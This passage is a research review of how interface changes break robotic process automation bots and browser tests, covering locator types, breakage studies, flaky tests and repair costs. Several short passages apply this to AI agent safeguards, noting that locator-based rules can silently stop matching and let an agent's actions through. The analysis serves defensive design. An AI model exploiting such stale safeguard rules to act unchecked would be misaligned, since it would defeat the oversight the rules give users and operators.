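# How interface changes break robotic process automation and browser tests, and what this implies for AI agent safeguards

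## How bots and browser tests find what they click, and how a change defeats them

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does office tasks by operating other programs through their screens. It opens windows, reads fields, types and clicks, much as an employee would. Each such program is called a bot, and most bots copy data between unconnected systems. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) gives the example of a university that hires hundreds of people a year and has to enter each one into separate systems for salaries, pensions, teaching and finance. Connecting such systems through their programming interfaces is usually more stable, but *Robotic process automation* (Plattfaut, Rehse and colleagues, 2024) points out that many systems have no such interface ready and that the work takes IT specialists. A bot can do without both because it fills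 in the same forms the clerk used to fill in.

An end-to-end test is a script that operates a whole application through its interface, as a user would, and checks the result. Developers run these tests after changing the software to check that what used to work still does. *Visual vs. DOM-Based Web Locators* (Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a script that types the name John.Doe and a password into a login page, clicks "Login", and then compares the name at the top of the home page with "John.Doe". That last step is an assertion, the statement in a test that compares what happened with what should have happened. Without the assertion, the same script could be a bot. *Erratum* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) treats web tests, crawlers and RPA as one problem because they all have to find an element on a page before they can use it.

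### Pointing at a button

A browser turns each web page into a tree, the Document Object Model (DOM), in which every form, field and button is a node inside a larger node. Programs can read this tree and change it, according to Mozilla's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, and that is how a script gets at the page. Here is the source of a small page whose form has one "Save" button:

```html
<html>
  <body>
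    <form id="profile">
      <input name="email">
      <button id="b17" class="btn-save" data-testid="save-profile">Save</button>
    </form>
  </body>
</html>
```

A locator is the expression a script uses to find one element, here the button. RPA vendors call it a "selector". Selenium's *Web elements* lists eight traditional kinds for Selenium, a widely used browser-automation tool, but they rely on a few basic methods. A script can find the button by its ID (`b17`), its visible text ("Save") or a CSS selector such as `button.btn-save`. CSS is the language that styles web pages, and its selectors pick out elements by tag, class or place among their neighbours. A script can also use XPath, a language for describing routes through a tree. An absolute XPath gives the whole route from the root, so `/html/body/form/button[1]` means the first button directly inside the form inside the body.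 A relative XPath can start from an element further down, so `//form[@id='profile']//button` means any button, at any depth, inside the form with the ID "profile".

The `data-testid` in the example is a test attribute, a label that developers add to an element so that scripts can find it. Users never see it. Playwright is another browser-automation tool, and its *Locators* page calls test attributes the most resilient choice, but for most purposes it recommends looking up an element by role and name, as in "the button named Save". The accessibility tree, a simplified description of a screen that browsers and operating systems give to assistive software such as screen readers, also contains roles and names. Windows programs have no DOM of their own, so bots that operate them find buttons through similar accessibility frameworks, as Microsoft's *Automate using UI elements* describes.

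Commercial RPA selectors tend to mix these ideas. UiPath, a large RPA vendor, defines a selector in its manual, *About Selectors*, as a fragment of text that stores the attributes of an element and its parents, so it is part description and part route. UiPath also warns against using attributes whose values change each time the program starts, because the selector will then fail to identify the element. An ID like `b17` would be suspect because it looks machine-generated.

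Image and coordinate locators bypass the tree. An image locator is a small picture of the button, which the tool searches for on the screen. A coordinate locator is a position, say 412 pixels from the left and 630 from the top. Leotta and colleagues call coordinates obsolete and "extremely fragile", since they fail when anything pushes the button down the page. RPA grew out of tools that replayed recorded mouse movements, and *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) presents the switch from coordinates to interface elements as the answer to shifting layouts. The switch did help with layout, but the tree changes too, sometimes without any visible change on the screen.

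### One button, three changes

Suppose the developers of the example page make one of three changes. They could wrap the form's contents in a new `<div>` to adjust the spacing, rename the class `btn-save` to `btn-primary`, or change the button's label from "Save" to "Done". The button would still do the same thing.

| Locator | New wrapper | Renamed class | Label now "Done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute XPath: `/html/body/form/button[1]` | fails | survives | survives |
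| CSS selector: `button.btn-save` | survives | fails | survives |
| Visible text: the button named "Save" | survives | survives | fails |
| Test attribute: `data-testid="save-profile"` | survives | survives | survives |

Each locator fails when someone changes the one property it relies on. The wrapper adds a level to the element's path, so the absolute XPath no longer finds the element, although a user might see no difference. Playwright's *Best Practices* gives an everyday example of the renamed class, in which a designer restyles a button and a test stops working. Locating an element by its text is safer against both changes. In The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, a manager at a renewable energy company recommends this for bots too, but the article also describes a bot that breaks because it searches for a field by its label and the next release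 changes the label.

The test attribute does best in the table, with two reservations. First, the website's developers have to add it and keep it, and a company whose bot works on a supplier's website usually has no say in that. Second, the table counts every survival as a success, but a locator that ignores the label survives harmful changes of wording as well as harmless ones. If the developers had changed the button's label to "Delete", and its function with it, the script would still have found the button by its test attribute and clicked it. Playwright's developers openly accept this trade-off and advise people to locate by role or text where the wording matters.

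### What a change does to the script

A breakage occurs when a script fails because the interface changed, although the function it uses still works. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura and Mehboob, 2026) uses the narrower term "locator break" when a structural change leaves a locator unable to find its target. Neither term covers a test that fails because the application has a bug, since tests are meant to catch bugs. For *Visual Web Test Repair* (2018), Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah ran old tests from four open-source web applications on successive new versions and counted 733 locator breakages and 94 failures that exposed real bugs.

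A locator often still finds the right element after a change. When it finds nothing, the cause can be small. Version 7.0.0 of AddressBook, one of the four applications, replaced a login button written as an `<input>` element with a `<button>` element that had the same label and position. The old test looked for an input with the value "Login", found none and stopped.

Whether such a miss raises an error depends on the command the programmer chose. O'Reilly's *Finding an element using the findElement method* explains that Selenium's command for finding a single element throws an exception when nothing matches, while its command for finding all matching elements returns an empty list. According to Microsoft's *Locating DOM elements using selectors*, the query functions built into browsers return an empty value or an empty list instead of raising an error. An RPA flow in Microsoft's Power Automate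 fails with a message that names the selector. So a script that has to click something will normally stop at a missing element, but a script that acts on every matching element will do nothing if none match, and finish without an error.

A wrong match occurs when a locator still finds an element after a change, but not the intended one. If a "Delete" button is added before "Save" on the example page, the absolute XPath, which selects the first button in the form, now matches "Delete", and the script clicks it without an error. The relative XPath, `//form[@id='profile']//button`, now matches both buttons. Selenium's single-element command returns the first match in the page, according to Selenium's *Finding web elements*, so it also selects "Delete". Playwright raises an error instead of clicking when more than one element matches. That check cannot catch the absolute XPath's mistake, because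 the absolute XPath still matches exactly one element.

This also happens on real pages. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) compares Zoom's home page in September 2022 with the redesign of January 2023. One CSS selector identified its target as the second item in a list. On the old page, that item was the link for calling the company's phone number, but on the new page it was "Support". A test would have clicked "Support" and continued for a while. Locators based on layout can be even more sensitive. Playwright's *Other locators* warns that a shift of one pixel may be enough to match a different element. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on a system for automating desktop programs, lists reordered buttons among the minor updates that can silently break RPA scripts.

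A script can also fail when it finds the right element but the workflow around it has changed. Leotta and colleagues describe a hypothetical security question added after the login page. The script clicks "Login" and then looks for the user's name on a home page that has not opened yet. The error appears one step late and names an element that has nothing wrong with it. In a real case, AddressBook version 7.0.0 inserted an intermediate page with a "Next" button before the form for new contacts, so the old test stopped at the "First name" field. Sometimes no error appears. If "Save" now opens a confirmation dialog, and clicking "Save" was the script's last step, the script ends normally without saving anything.

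Stocco and colleagues classify breakages by whether and when they stop the test. A direct breakage stops the test at the step that needs repair, a propagated one stops it at a later step, and a silent one never stops it. Of their 733 breakages, 695 were locators that found nothing, and all of these were direct. They count the inserted page in this group because it also stops the test when a locator finds nothing. The other 38 were wrong matches, about a third of them propagated. They observed no silent breakages, but this is only partly reassuring because they don't describe inspecting tests that kept passing, where any silent breakages would be found.

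AddressBook shows how easily a wrong match could arise. Once somebody has repaired the test to get past the new page, it types the first and last names correctly but puts the company's name into the "Nickname" field, because it finds input fields by counting them and the count has shifted. Only an assertion about the company field would be sure to catch this, and a bot has no such check unless somebody builds one in. Plattfaut and colleagues retell a panelist's story about a bot that copied exchange rates from a website into a company's SAP system. When the website's interface changed, the bot began to enter wrong data, and the company needed a week to find and fix the problem, partly because people no longer remembered how the step worked. The story is a single anecdote with no technical detail, but a wrong match seems the most likely explanation, since a bot that found no rate would more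 likely have stopped. Van der Aalst and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a bot can start making wrong decisions when its surroundings change, and that nobody may notice for some time.

### Broken or flaky

A test can also fail without a bug or an interface change because it is flaky, meaning that it both passes and fails on the same version of the software. Timing is a common cause. The script looks for a button before the page has finished loading it, then finds it on the next run because the page loads faster. Rerunning the test on the same version usually distinguishes a flaky test from one with a broken locator, since the flaky test eventually passes while the other keeps failing until somebody edits the test or the page.

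Brisset and colleagues note that a page can vary without a new release, because its content differs or because the site serves another region or language. A locator that fits only one of these variants will pass on some visits and fail on others. These failures look like flakiness in the log, but the fix is still a better locator. A raw count of failed runs therefore mixes failures caused by changed interfaces, slow pages and real bugs, so it is a poor measure of interface change until someone sorts the failures by cause.

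Safeguards for AI agents are checks outside the agent's own reasoning that block, hide or ask for approval of certain actions or data. Some recognise what they protect the way tests and bots do, by a locator, a label or a position in the page. Renaming a class can break these safeguards too, so the record of broken tests and bots matters to anyone who relies on them. A test stops if it can't find a button it has to click, but a safeguard rule that matches nothing may let the agent's click through.

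## Old scripts rerun on new versions of the same site

The most direct way to measure breakage is to write a script for one version of an application and run it unchanged on a later version. A researcher can then look at each failure and work out what caused it. A project's own history is harder to interpret because, as Santos de Moura and Mehboob point out, developers also edit locators that still work.

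### Eight applications, one version at a time

Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, followed eight open-source web applications through 453 versions. Few open-source applications came with tests, so she made her own in Selenium IDE, which records a person's clicks and typing in the browser and replays them as a script. For each application, she recorded tests until they had used every input field and clickable item at least once. She then ran them on the next version, noted every breakage, repaired the tests, and added new ones for new functions before moving on to the version after that, so no test was ever more than one version out of date.

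She counted 1,065 breakages and sorted them by what had failed in the test:

| What failed in the test | Breakages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Locators | 784 | 73.6% |
| Input values and assertions | 162 | 15.2% |
| Pop-up boxes | 53 | 5.0% |
| Page reloads | 38 | 3.6% |
| Session timeouts | 28 | 2.6% |

The largest group, 474 breakages, came from locators that relied on an attribute such as an ID, a name or a class. Version 7.00.07 of PHPFusion, a system for running websites, changed a text field's ID from "user_name" to "AdminUsername", so the old test could no longer find the field. Many changes were smaller, such as capitalising a name. Breakages that did not involve locators had more varied causes. For example, a drop-down list might no longer offer the option the test selected, or a form might require a field the test left empty.

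Two sets of figures from this research are in circulation, and both are correct. Hammoudi first found 722 breakages in 300 versions of five applications and built her classification from them. She then checked it on 153 versions of three more applications, and all 343 breakages she found there fitted. Adrian Colyer's blog summary, *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, opens with the 722 and mentions the 343 further down. The abstract of the conference paper with the same title (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella, 2016) gives the totals of 453 versions and 1,065 breakages. *WATERFALL* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, 2016) repeats those totals along with the 73.6%, which covers all eight applications.

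The 73.6% is easy to over-interpret because Hammoudi classified each breakage by what failed in the test, not by what the developers had done to cause it. If they inserted a new page and the test then looked for a button that wasn't there, she counted a locator breakage, even though a better locator wouldn't have helped. She also counted each fault separately, so a single locator that needed corrections to an attribute, a level of the tree and a position number added three to the total.

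The 1,065 breakages over 445 updates averaged about 2.4 per update, for suites that ended up with between 36 and 57 tests. All 48 of PHPFusion's updates caused at least one breakage, while 20 of AddressBook's 78 updates caused none. No update of either application caused more than eight. A team that repairs its tests at every version can expect frequent, small repairs, at least on applications like these.

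### Recorded tests and programmed tests

Colyer notes that Hammoudi's counts can't show whether attribute locators are worse than other kinds, because nobody knows how often her tests used each kind. Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues did count each kind in their own tests for *Capture-Replay vs. Programmable Web Testing* (2013). They wrote 196 tests for six open-source applications and ran them on a later major release of each, between eight months and almost five years newer. Fewer than 2% of the 459 ID locators broke, compared with roughly 12–20% of locators that used names, link text or CSS and 60% of the 791 XPaths. XPaths made up 29% of all locators but about 65% of the broken ones. So Hammoudi's many attribute breakages probably reflect how often her tests relied on attributes.

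Leotta and colleagues mainly wanted to compare costs. They built every test twice, once by recording it in Selenium IDE and once by programming it with Selenium WebDriver, a library for controlling a browser from code. The programmed tests used page objects. A page object is a piece of code that holds the locators for one page, so that all the tests that visit the page can share them. Two of the authors, whom the paper describes as junior developers, worked as a pair and timed themselves. Added up over the six applications, their results were:

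| | Recorded tests | Programmed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 857 minutes | 1,389 minutes |
| Time to repair after one major release | 604 minutes | 401 minutes |
| Tests that needed repair | 180 of 196 | 143 of 196 |
| Locators that needed changing | 727 of 2,735 | 162 of 487 |

Depending on the application, programming the tests took 32–112% longer than recording them, and repairing them took 16–51% less time. To find the point where the extra work pays off, Leotta and colleagues divide the extra building time by the repair time saved per release:

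n = (P₀ − C₀) / (C′ − P′)

Here C₀ and P₀ are the times to build the recorded and the programmed tests, and C′ and P′ are the times to repair them after a release. For Claroline, an online learning platform, programming the tests took 78 minutes longer than recording them and saved 48 minutes of repairs at the next release, so n is about 1.6 releases. The median n was about two. For the bug tracker MantisBT, n was eleven, because its tests seldom visited the same pages and so had few page objects to share. The formula assumes that repairs after every later release take as long as those timed in the study.

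Repairing the recorded tests after one release took 70% as long as recording them had, and for three of the six applications, repairing them took longer than recording them. These were major releases of mature applications, often years apart, so the ratio would presumably be lower for a small update.

Claroline's developers changed one attribute of the login button, which broke all 40 recorded tests because each began by logging in. Leotta and colleagues had to edit all 40 scripts to repair the recorded tests, but only one page object to repair the programmed ones.

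### 120 live websites

Hammoudi and Leotta's team both worked with open-source applications that they could install and keep unchanged during testing. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who’s to Blame?*, used live commercial websites, which their owners can change at any time. Their scripts came from Mind2Web, a mid-2023 dataset of tasks that people carried out on 137 popular websites, with each page saved and each click recorded. Zhang and colleagues left out 17 sites, including some that had shut down and some that blocked automated visitors. The remaining 120 include shops, travel sites, job boards and public services.

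A program turned the recorded tasks into 2,052 Selenium scripts. It followed the usual advice on locators, choosing an element's ID where there was one and using its absolute position in the page only as a last resort. The scripts waited for elements to appear and dismissed cookie banners. For each site, Zhang and colleagues then picked the script with the most steps. These 120 scripts averaged just under 20 lines of code.

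All 120 scripts failed when the researchers ran them on the current websites in late 2024. The researchers repaired each script one failure at a time until it passed at least twice. When they ran the repaired scripts again about six months later, in early 2025, 98 (81.7%) failed and 22 passed. A language model later found working fixes for most of the 98.

| Cause | Late 2024: scripts affected | Early 2025: scripts that failed |
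|---|---|---|
| Fragile or ambiguous locator | 99 | 24 |
| Incidental interface update | 69 | 50 |
| Test data out of date | 42 | 5 |
| Changed workflow | 30 | 12 |
| Selenium could not locate the element | 29 | 0 |
| Selenium treated an element as ready too early | 26 | 1 |
| Script did not wait for related elements | 24 | 2 |
| Selenium did not scroll far enough | 17 | 0 |
| Mishandled window or tab | 14 | 0 |
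| Unexpected pop-up from the site | 8 | 1 |
| Element inside nested shadow DOMs (sealed-off parts of the page) | 7 | 1 |
| Duplicate elements | 6 | 1 |
| Nested iframes (pages inside pages) | 2 | 0 |
| Advertisements or other third-party content | 2 | 1 |

The two columns count causes of failure differently. For late 2024, Zhang and colleagues recorded every cause they encountered while getting a script to work, so most scripts appear in several rows. The early 2025 numbers add up to 98, one cause per failed script. The fall from 99 to 24 in the top row therefore doesn't show that the repaired locators were four times as good.

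Zhang and colleagues use "incidental interface update" to mean a minor change to the screen or the DOM, often a side effect of unrelated development work. These updates caused 50 of the 98 failures in early 2025. They often changed or removed element IDs, and some changed `data-testid` attributes, which shows that developers do not always leave test attributes unchanged. The paper does not give separate counts for IDs and test attributes.

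It also differs from the result of Leotta and colleagues, who found that IDs hardly ever broke in their tests. The kind of site most likely explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues observe that some modern web applications, or the frameworks beneath them, automatically generate IDs that can change and provide no test attributes. They still recommend that developers put a test attribute on every interactive element, which seems right because the alternatives are mostly worse.

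Incidental updates and fragile locators are hard to tell apart. In both cases a script typically looks for an element and doesn't find it, and the label depends on whether the person reading the failure blames the website or the script. Two authors labelled the late 2024 failures independently and mostly agreed. Both groups should be counted when measuring how often a changed page breaks a script, and together they make up 74 of the 98 failures.

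### How far to trust the 81.7%

All 120 scripts failed in late 2024, but website changes may not have caused every failure. Zhang and colleagues generated the scripts from saved pages and couldn't run them on the websites of 2023, so some may never have worked. Several common causes in the table could stop a script even on an unchanged website. A script that failed because Selenium didn't scroll far enough might also have failed on the day of the recording, and a booking script would fail once the date it entered had expired.

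The early 2025 run doesn't have this problem, because every script had passed on the live site about six months earlier. All 120 could be made to pass, which also suggests that most of the functions they used had survived until late 2024, even where the route to them had changed. Zhang and colleagues defend the long gaps between runs by citing research on companies that let tests decay and then repair them in one large effort.

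Not all of the 98 failures are breakages in the strict sense. The narrowest count includes only the 74 scripts that failed because of incidental updates or fragile locators, or 62% of the 120 scripts. Adding the 12 that failed because a workflow had changed raises the share to 72%. The other 12 failures had causes such as outdated test data, timing and pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues describe no repeat runs in early 2025, so a few of the failures may have been flaky.

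Zhang and colleagues may also have missed some breakages. Their scripts consist of clicks, typing and selections, and they do not mention assertions, so a script that clicked the wrong button and still reached its last line would count among the 22 that passed. Hammoudi's tables sort breakages by cause, so they don't show how many were silent in this way either. Rerunning old scripts is a poor way to find locators that match the wrong element, though it works well for finding those that match nothing.

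The choice of scripts matters more than any of this. Zhang and colleagues deliberately took the longest task on each site because long tasks expose more kinds of failure. A long script also has more chances to fail, since one broken step is enough. Some simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. If a script has n steps and each one survives six months with probability p, independently of the others, then the whole script survives with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to the observed 18.3% gives:

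| Steps in the script | Chance that one step survives six months |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.92 |

Scripts of about 20 lines probably have 10 to 20 steps, since some lines may be comments or set-up. At the same rates per step, between 29% and 54% of these scripts would survive six months, compared with 18% of the long ones. An average Mind2Web task is shorter, with 7.3 actions.

This illustration assumes that all steps are equally fragile, that each failure comes from a single step, and that steps fail independently. These assumptions are certainly false to some degree, and the Claroline login button has already shown that steps don't fail independently. Leotta and colleagues report results for both whole tests and single locators, which allows a rough check. Their recorded tests had about 14 locators each, and 8% of the tests needed no repair. The same arithmetic would imply that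 16% of locators had changed, but the real share was 27%. Broken locators were concentrated in the same tests, so counting failed tests understated how many locators had changed. If the live websites behaved similarly, single steps survived less often than the table suggests, although failures from outdated data and timing bias the table in the opposite direction.

The single step is the more useful unit for an agent safeguard, because a rule that recognises one "Delete" button by its locator is more like one step of a script than a whole test. On these figures, roughly 8–16% of such rules would stop working within six months, compared with 81.7% of whole scripts. But a site may need many rules. If ten rules each have an 84% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is only 18%, because the risks compound as they did in the ten-step scripts.

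In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) found far slower decay in tasks from the same dataset, at 3.3% in three months compared with 81.7% in about six. About a year after Mind2Web's release, they tried 780 of its tasks on the live websites and found that 96, or 12%, no longer applied. They discarded another 142 that were ambiguous or hard to check and kept 542. Over the next three months, 7 of the 542 expired and the recorded route changed for 11 more, which together make up the 3.3%.

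The method probably explains most of the gap. Pan and colleagues excluded tasks tied to particular dates and did not select for length. Where possible, they checked progress by the page's address instead of by an element on the page, because they expected element paths to go out of date. When they replayed a task, a matching tool found the element for each step again from its stored path, value and coordinates, and a person checked the results. A task could therefore count as unchanged even if a script with a single fixed locator would have failed on it. The two studies are compatible if most tasks remain possible for a long time while the exact path to each button keeps changing.

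These studies do not show how much upkeep a team should plan for. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving, for example, 15–20% of testing effort for maintenance, but they did not measure how long their repairs took or what share of testing time such repairs consume. Leotta and colleagues timed their repairs, but only for one release of each application and with two people who had written the tests themselves.

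## Test suites observed in daily use: locator edits, flaky failures and repair hours

When researchers rerun old scripts, they choose which scripts to keep and when to repair them. In daily use, developers repair some tests at once, put off repairing others for months and delete a few. Version histories, issue trackers and a handful of company studies record these choices and give some idea of how much work the upkeep takes.

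### How often developers edit their tests

In *Prevalence and Maintenance of Automated Functional Tests for Web Applications*, Christophe, Stevens and colleagues (2014) studied the version histories of eight open-source web applications that made heavy use of Selenium. They counted the commits (saved sets of file changes) between one edit to the Selenium tests and the next. The median gap was four commits, or about half a day, and three quarters of the gaps were nine commits or shorter.

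For that last figure, Christophe and colleagues counted every commit that touched at least one Selenium file for any reason, including adding a new test. The figure doesn't measure what share of the files changed or how many of the changes were caused by locators. Santos de Moura and Mehboob later misreport it as evidence that locators caused up to 75% of Selenium test files to change every nine commits.

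The eight projects also differed widely in how often they edited their tests. OpenLMIS, a logistics system, averaged about five commits between test edits, while Zanata, a program for translators, averaged about 66. A Zanata developer explained that the team updated its Selenium tests for each release rather than each new feature. A portal for sharing brain-recording data averaged 75. Its developers deleted all their Selenium tests in March 2014, shortly after the researchers had collected data for the study, because the tests had become obsolete.

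A suite can need attention every few days even though each of its files rarely changes. Christophe and colleagues counted a test file as ended when someone deleted it or rewrote more than about a third of its lines at once. Three quarters of the ended files had been edited at most three times. Di Meglio, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Adoption and Maintenance of Web GUI Testing*, found a similar pattern in a larger and newer collection of 472 projects, most of which use Playwright or Cypress, another browser-automation tool. Their median test file lasted 372 days and was edited three times, while developers made about 450 commits to the application.

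Di Meglio and colleagues take this as evidence that interface tests are less fragile than their reputation suggests. They concede that neglect could produce the same numbers, but they give that possibility too little weight. A test that nobody runs needs no edits, so it looks sturdy in a version history. So does a test that has lost its assertion, or whose assertion holds for any page, because it passes whatever the developers change.

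Other figures from the same study suggest that interface tests are often neglected. Many projects wrote their tests in an initial burst and changed them little afterwards. The median project had 104 people working on application code but only four who ever edited the interface tests, so if one or two people left, there could be no one who understood the suite.

The collection also includes only projects that had interface tests in May 2024, so it leaves out any that had abandoned them by then. A suite like the brain-recording portal's would be missing, although it would show how upkeep fails.

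### Which edits repaired a broken locator

Most edits to tests don't involve locators. Across 83 projects that use Selenium, Di Meglio and colleagues counted an average of 272 assertions added and 194 removed over a project's life, compared with 41 locators added and 64 removed. Christophe and colleagues also found more changes to assertions than to locators. Their figures for six projects add up to about 8,300 and 3,400, respectively. They may have undercounted locators, though, because they describe their program as looking for calls named "findBy", while Selenium's usual command is "findElement".

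Hammoudi counted only failures when she attributed 73.6% of breakages to locators, so her result does not necessarily contradict this one. Developers also edit assertions to check new functions or to match new text. In one of Christophe's projects, a gene database, developers often had to update long genome strings in the assertions.

Developers removed IDs more often than any other locator, with 15 removals per project and only six additions. Zhang and colleagues also found that IDs often changed on live websites. Di Meglio and colleagues suggest that testers replace IDs with XPaths or CSS selectors, but in their own counts, developers also removed those two more often than they added them.

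None of these counts shows whether a locator had stopped working when someone edited it. Santos de Moura and Mehboob found a way to check this, by putting the old locator back and running the test again. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 359 projects from the collection that Di Meglio and colleagues studied, all with tests in Playwright or Cypress, and listed the test files in each project's latest version.
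2. A program compared these files before and after every commit that had changed them. Where a line with one locator had given way to a line with another, it recorded a locator change.
3. They picked the ten projects with the most locator changes and tried to rebuild the old versions of each application, so that the tests could run again. They succeeded with four. The other six lacked documentation, settings or software that the old versions depended on.
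4. For each change in these four projects, they ran the test file with the new locator on the application as it stood at that commit. They continued only if the test passed.
5. They put the old locator back, kept everything else the same and ran the test again. If it failed, they counted a locator break. If it passed, they concluded that the developers had changed the locator as a precaution.

In the second step, the researchers found 9,572 locator changes in 211 of the 359 projects. The four projects they could rebuild contained 1,278 of these changes, 580 of which passed the check in step 4.

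| Project | Changes checked | True breaks | Precautionary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular-Slickgrid | 270 | 258 | 12 |
| Koenig | 155 | 93 | 62 |
| NASA's Open MCT | 88 | 48 | 40 |
| Playwright | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| Total | 580 | 449 | 131 |

Of the checked changes, 77% repaired a locator that had broken, but this falls to 62% without the Angular-Slickgrid project. The four projects were the ones that still ran among the ten with the most locator changes, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all 9,572 changes. At least in these projects, a count of locator edits overstates breakage.

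The check can overcount or undercount breaks. Santos de Moura and Mehboob don't mention repeating their runs, so a flaky test that failed in step 5 would count as a break. So would a test that developers had rewritten to follow a new feature, although strictly nothing had broken. If the old locator matched the wrong element and the test passed anyway, the change would count as precautionary. The search also started from the latest version of each project, so it missed all edits to test files that had since been deleted.

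### Flaky failures and what they cost

Flaky tests, which fail only on some runs, add to the maintenance work. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) examines 235 flaky interface tests from 62 web and Android projects and works out the cause of each from the developers' notes and code changes.

| Cause | Web tests | Android tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test did not wait for data, drawing or an animation | 79 | 27 |
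| Platforms or screen layouts differed | 25 | 19 |
| Test could not reliably select the right element | 13 | 3 |
| Other trouble with the testing tool | 10 | 14 |
| Mistake in the test's own logic | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 152 | 83 |

Waiting problems account for about 45% of the 235 cases and just over half of those on the web. In one project, the test waited until a button was displayed and then clicked it, but sometimes a fading background still covered the button. Another project's calendar test was flaky only on the first two days of a month. Only 16 cases came from trouble selecting elements, so better locators would fix few flaky tests. However, the sample underrepresents locators that fail every time, because Romano and colleagues searched for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent", which developers have little reason to use for such failures.

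Estimates of the cost of flaky tests vary widely. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao and Kamei, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that investigating flaky failures cost Microsoft about $7.2 million for a single product. It also cites an analysis of GitHub commits in which one commit in eleven had at least one failure caused by a flaky test. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) cites a much lower cost from an industrial case study, in which developers spent 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests, at a cost of $2,250 a month.

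Organisation size may explain much of the gap. If 1.28% of developers' time costs $2,250 a month, all of it costs about $176,000, which would pay for a fairly small team. The two figures also measure different work, since Microsoft's covers investigation and the smaller one covers repair.

The most recent industrial figures come from *FlakyGuard* (2025), a paper on a tool that repairs flaky tests automatically. Nineteen developers estimated how much time the tool had saved them per test. Eleven put it at a day or less, six at one to two days and two at two to four days. These developers liked the tool, and nobody timed the work. Their estimates are still in line with *FlakeRanker* (2025), which reports that diagnosing and fixing a flaky failure can take up to 48 hours at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. The TELUS figure also covers failures in other automated jobs, such as software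 builds.

Multiplying the repair time per test by the number of flaky tests would probably overstate the total. Parry and colleagues examined 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to groups of tests that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. Failures in a group often share a cause, so one repair may fix them all, much as correcting one page object repaired every test that used Claroline's login button.

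### Rerun, quarantine or ignore

Few teams investigate every flaky failure. A common response, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), is to rerun the failed test and accept the result if one rerun passes. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) gives an example from TELUS in which a job passed only on its third rerun. Some teams quarantine a flaky test, so it still runs but can no longer block a release. Others delete the test and lose whatever it checked. Developers did this in 73 (31%) of the 235 cases that Romano and colleagues studied.

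Some projects use a program to file a report whenever an automated run fails. Di Meglio and colleagues found 600 closed reports of this kind about interface tests, of which 244 (40.7%) had closed because nobody had acted on them for a long time. Developers dealt with about 95% of the reports written by people. Of the 244 neglected reports, 85 had a label for flaky or slow tests, and some of the 159 without one may have pointed to real bugs.

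The best evidence on what a team could miss comes from Chromium, an open-source browser project. When a Chromium test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, it labels the test flaky and lets the new version through, but if all of them fail, it blocks the new version. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 consecutive test rounds, which covered about nine months and included 1.8 million failures. They asked what would happen if developers relied on software that predicts, from the words in a test's code, whether the test is flaky.

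The predictions of which failures were flaky had a precision of 99.2%, but developers who followed them would have dismissed 76.2% of the failures that revealed a real fault. This is possible because flaky failures are much more common than real ones. Suppose that 10,000 tests fail and 100 of the failures are real. A program that dismisses 9,500 failures as flaky, including 76 of the real ones, is still right about 99.2% of those it dismisses.

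More than a third of the faults in Chromium came to light through tests that had been flaky at some other time. Ignoring every test with a history of flakiness will therefore miss real faults, even if every test is labelled correctly. When Haben and colleagues trained their software to judge each failure instead of each test, it dismissed 20.3% of the real failures, which they still considered too many for practical use.

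Chromium's developers did not use these predictions, so the 76.2% is the loss they would have had under such a policy. The study also counts a failure as real if every rerun fails, so it would include a test with a broken locator and leave out a bug that appears only occasionally. Haben and colleagues also mention a system at Apple that did better. It scored tests by how often their results flipped, and it reduced flakiness by 44% while losing less than 1% of the faults that the tests could detect.

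Direct observations of a missed bug are rare. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) reports one from an interview with a practitioner who described a flaky test. The researchers realised that the test failed intermittently because the feature itself was faulty. Rerunning such a test until it passes hides the bug.

Frequent false alarms also change how people work. One practitioner in the same study had a project whose tests failed for the first five days of every month, during which no one could tell whether new work had broken anything. Another said that, in the worst case, developers write fewer tests to avoid the trouble. A third thought an unreliable suite leads to more unreliable tests. In a survey of 121 developers for *Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Castelluccio and Palomba, 2019), the vast majority considered flakiness a significant problem,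 and some said it affected schedules and their trust in the suite. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review that also covers industry blogs, reports that Spotify's engineers called lost confidence the real harm.

All of this evidence is self-reported by developers. None of these studies measured whether people who had seen many false alarms reacted more slowly to a real one or missed it more often. The neglected reports in the issue trackers come closest to showing this, and they suggest that people learn to ignore automatic warnings. If so, people would also learn to ignore a safeguard that raises a false alarm after every redesign.

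### Repair hours at Saab, Siemens and Spotify

Companies seldom publish how long they spend repairing tests. Christophe and colleagues cite a 2009 paper that put the cost to Accenture, a consulting firm, at $120 million a year, but that total doesn't show how much work each test took. The most detailed timings come from Alégroth, Feldt and Kolström (2016), in *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry*. They repaired a neglected suite at Saab, which makes air-traffic management systems. The tests located buttons by their pictures, so the timings may not apply exactly to tests that use the DOM.

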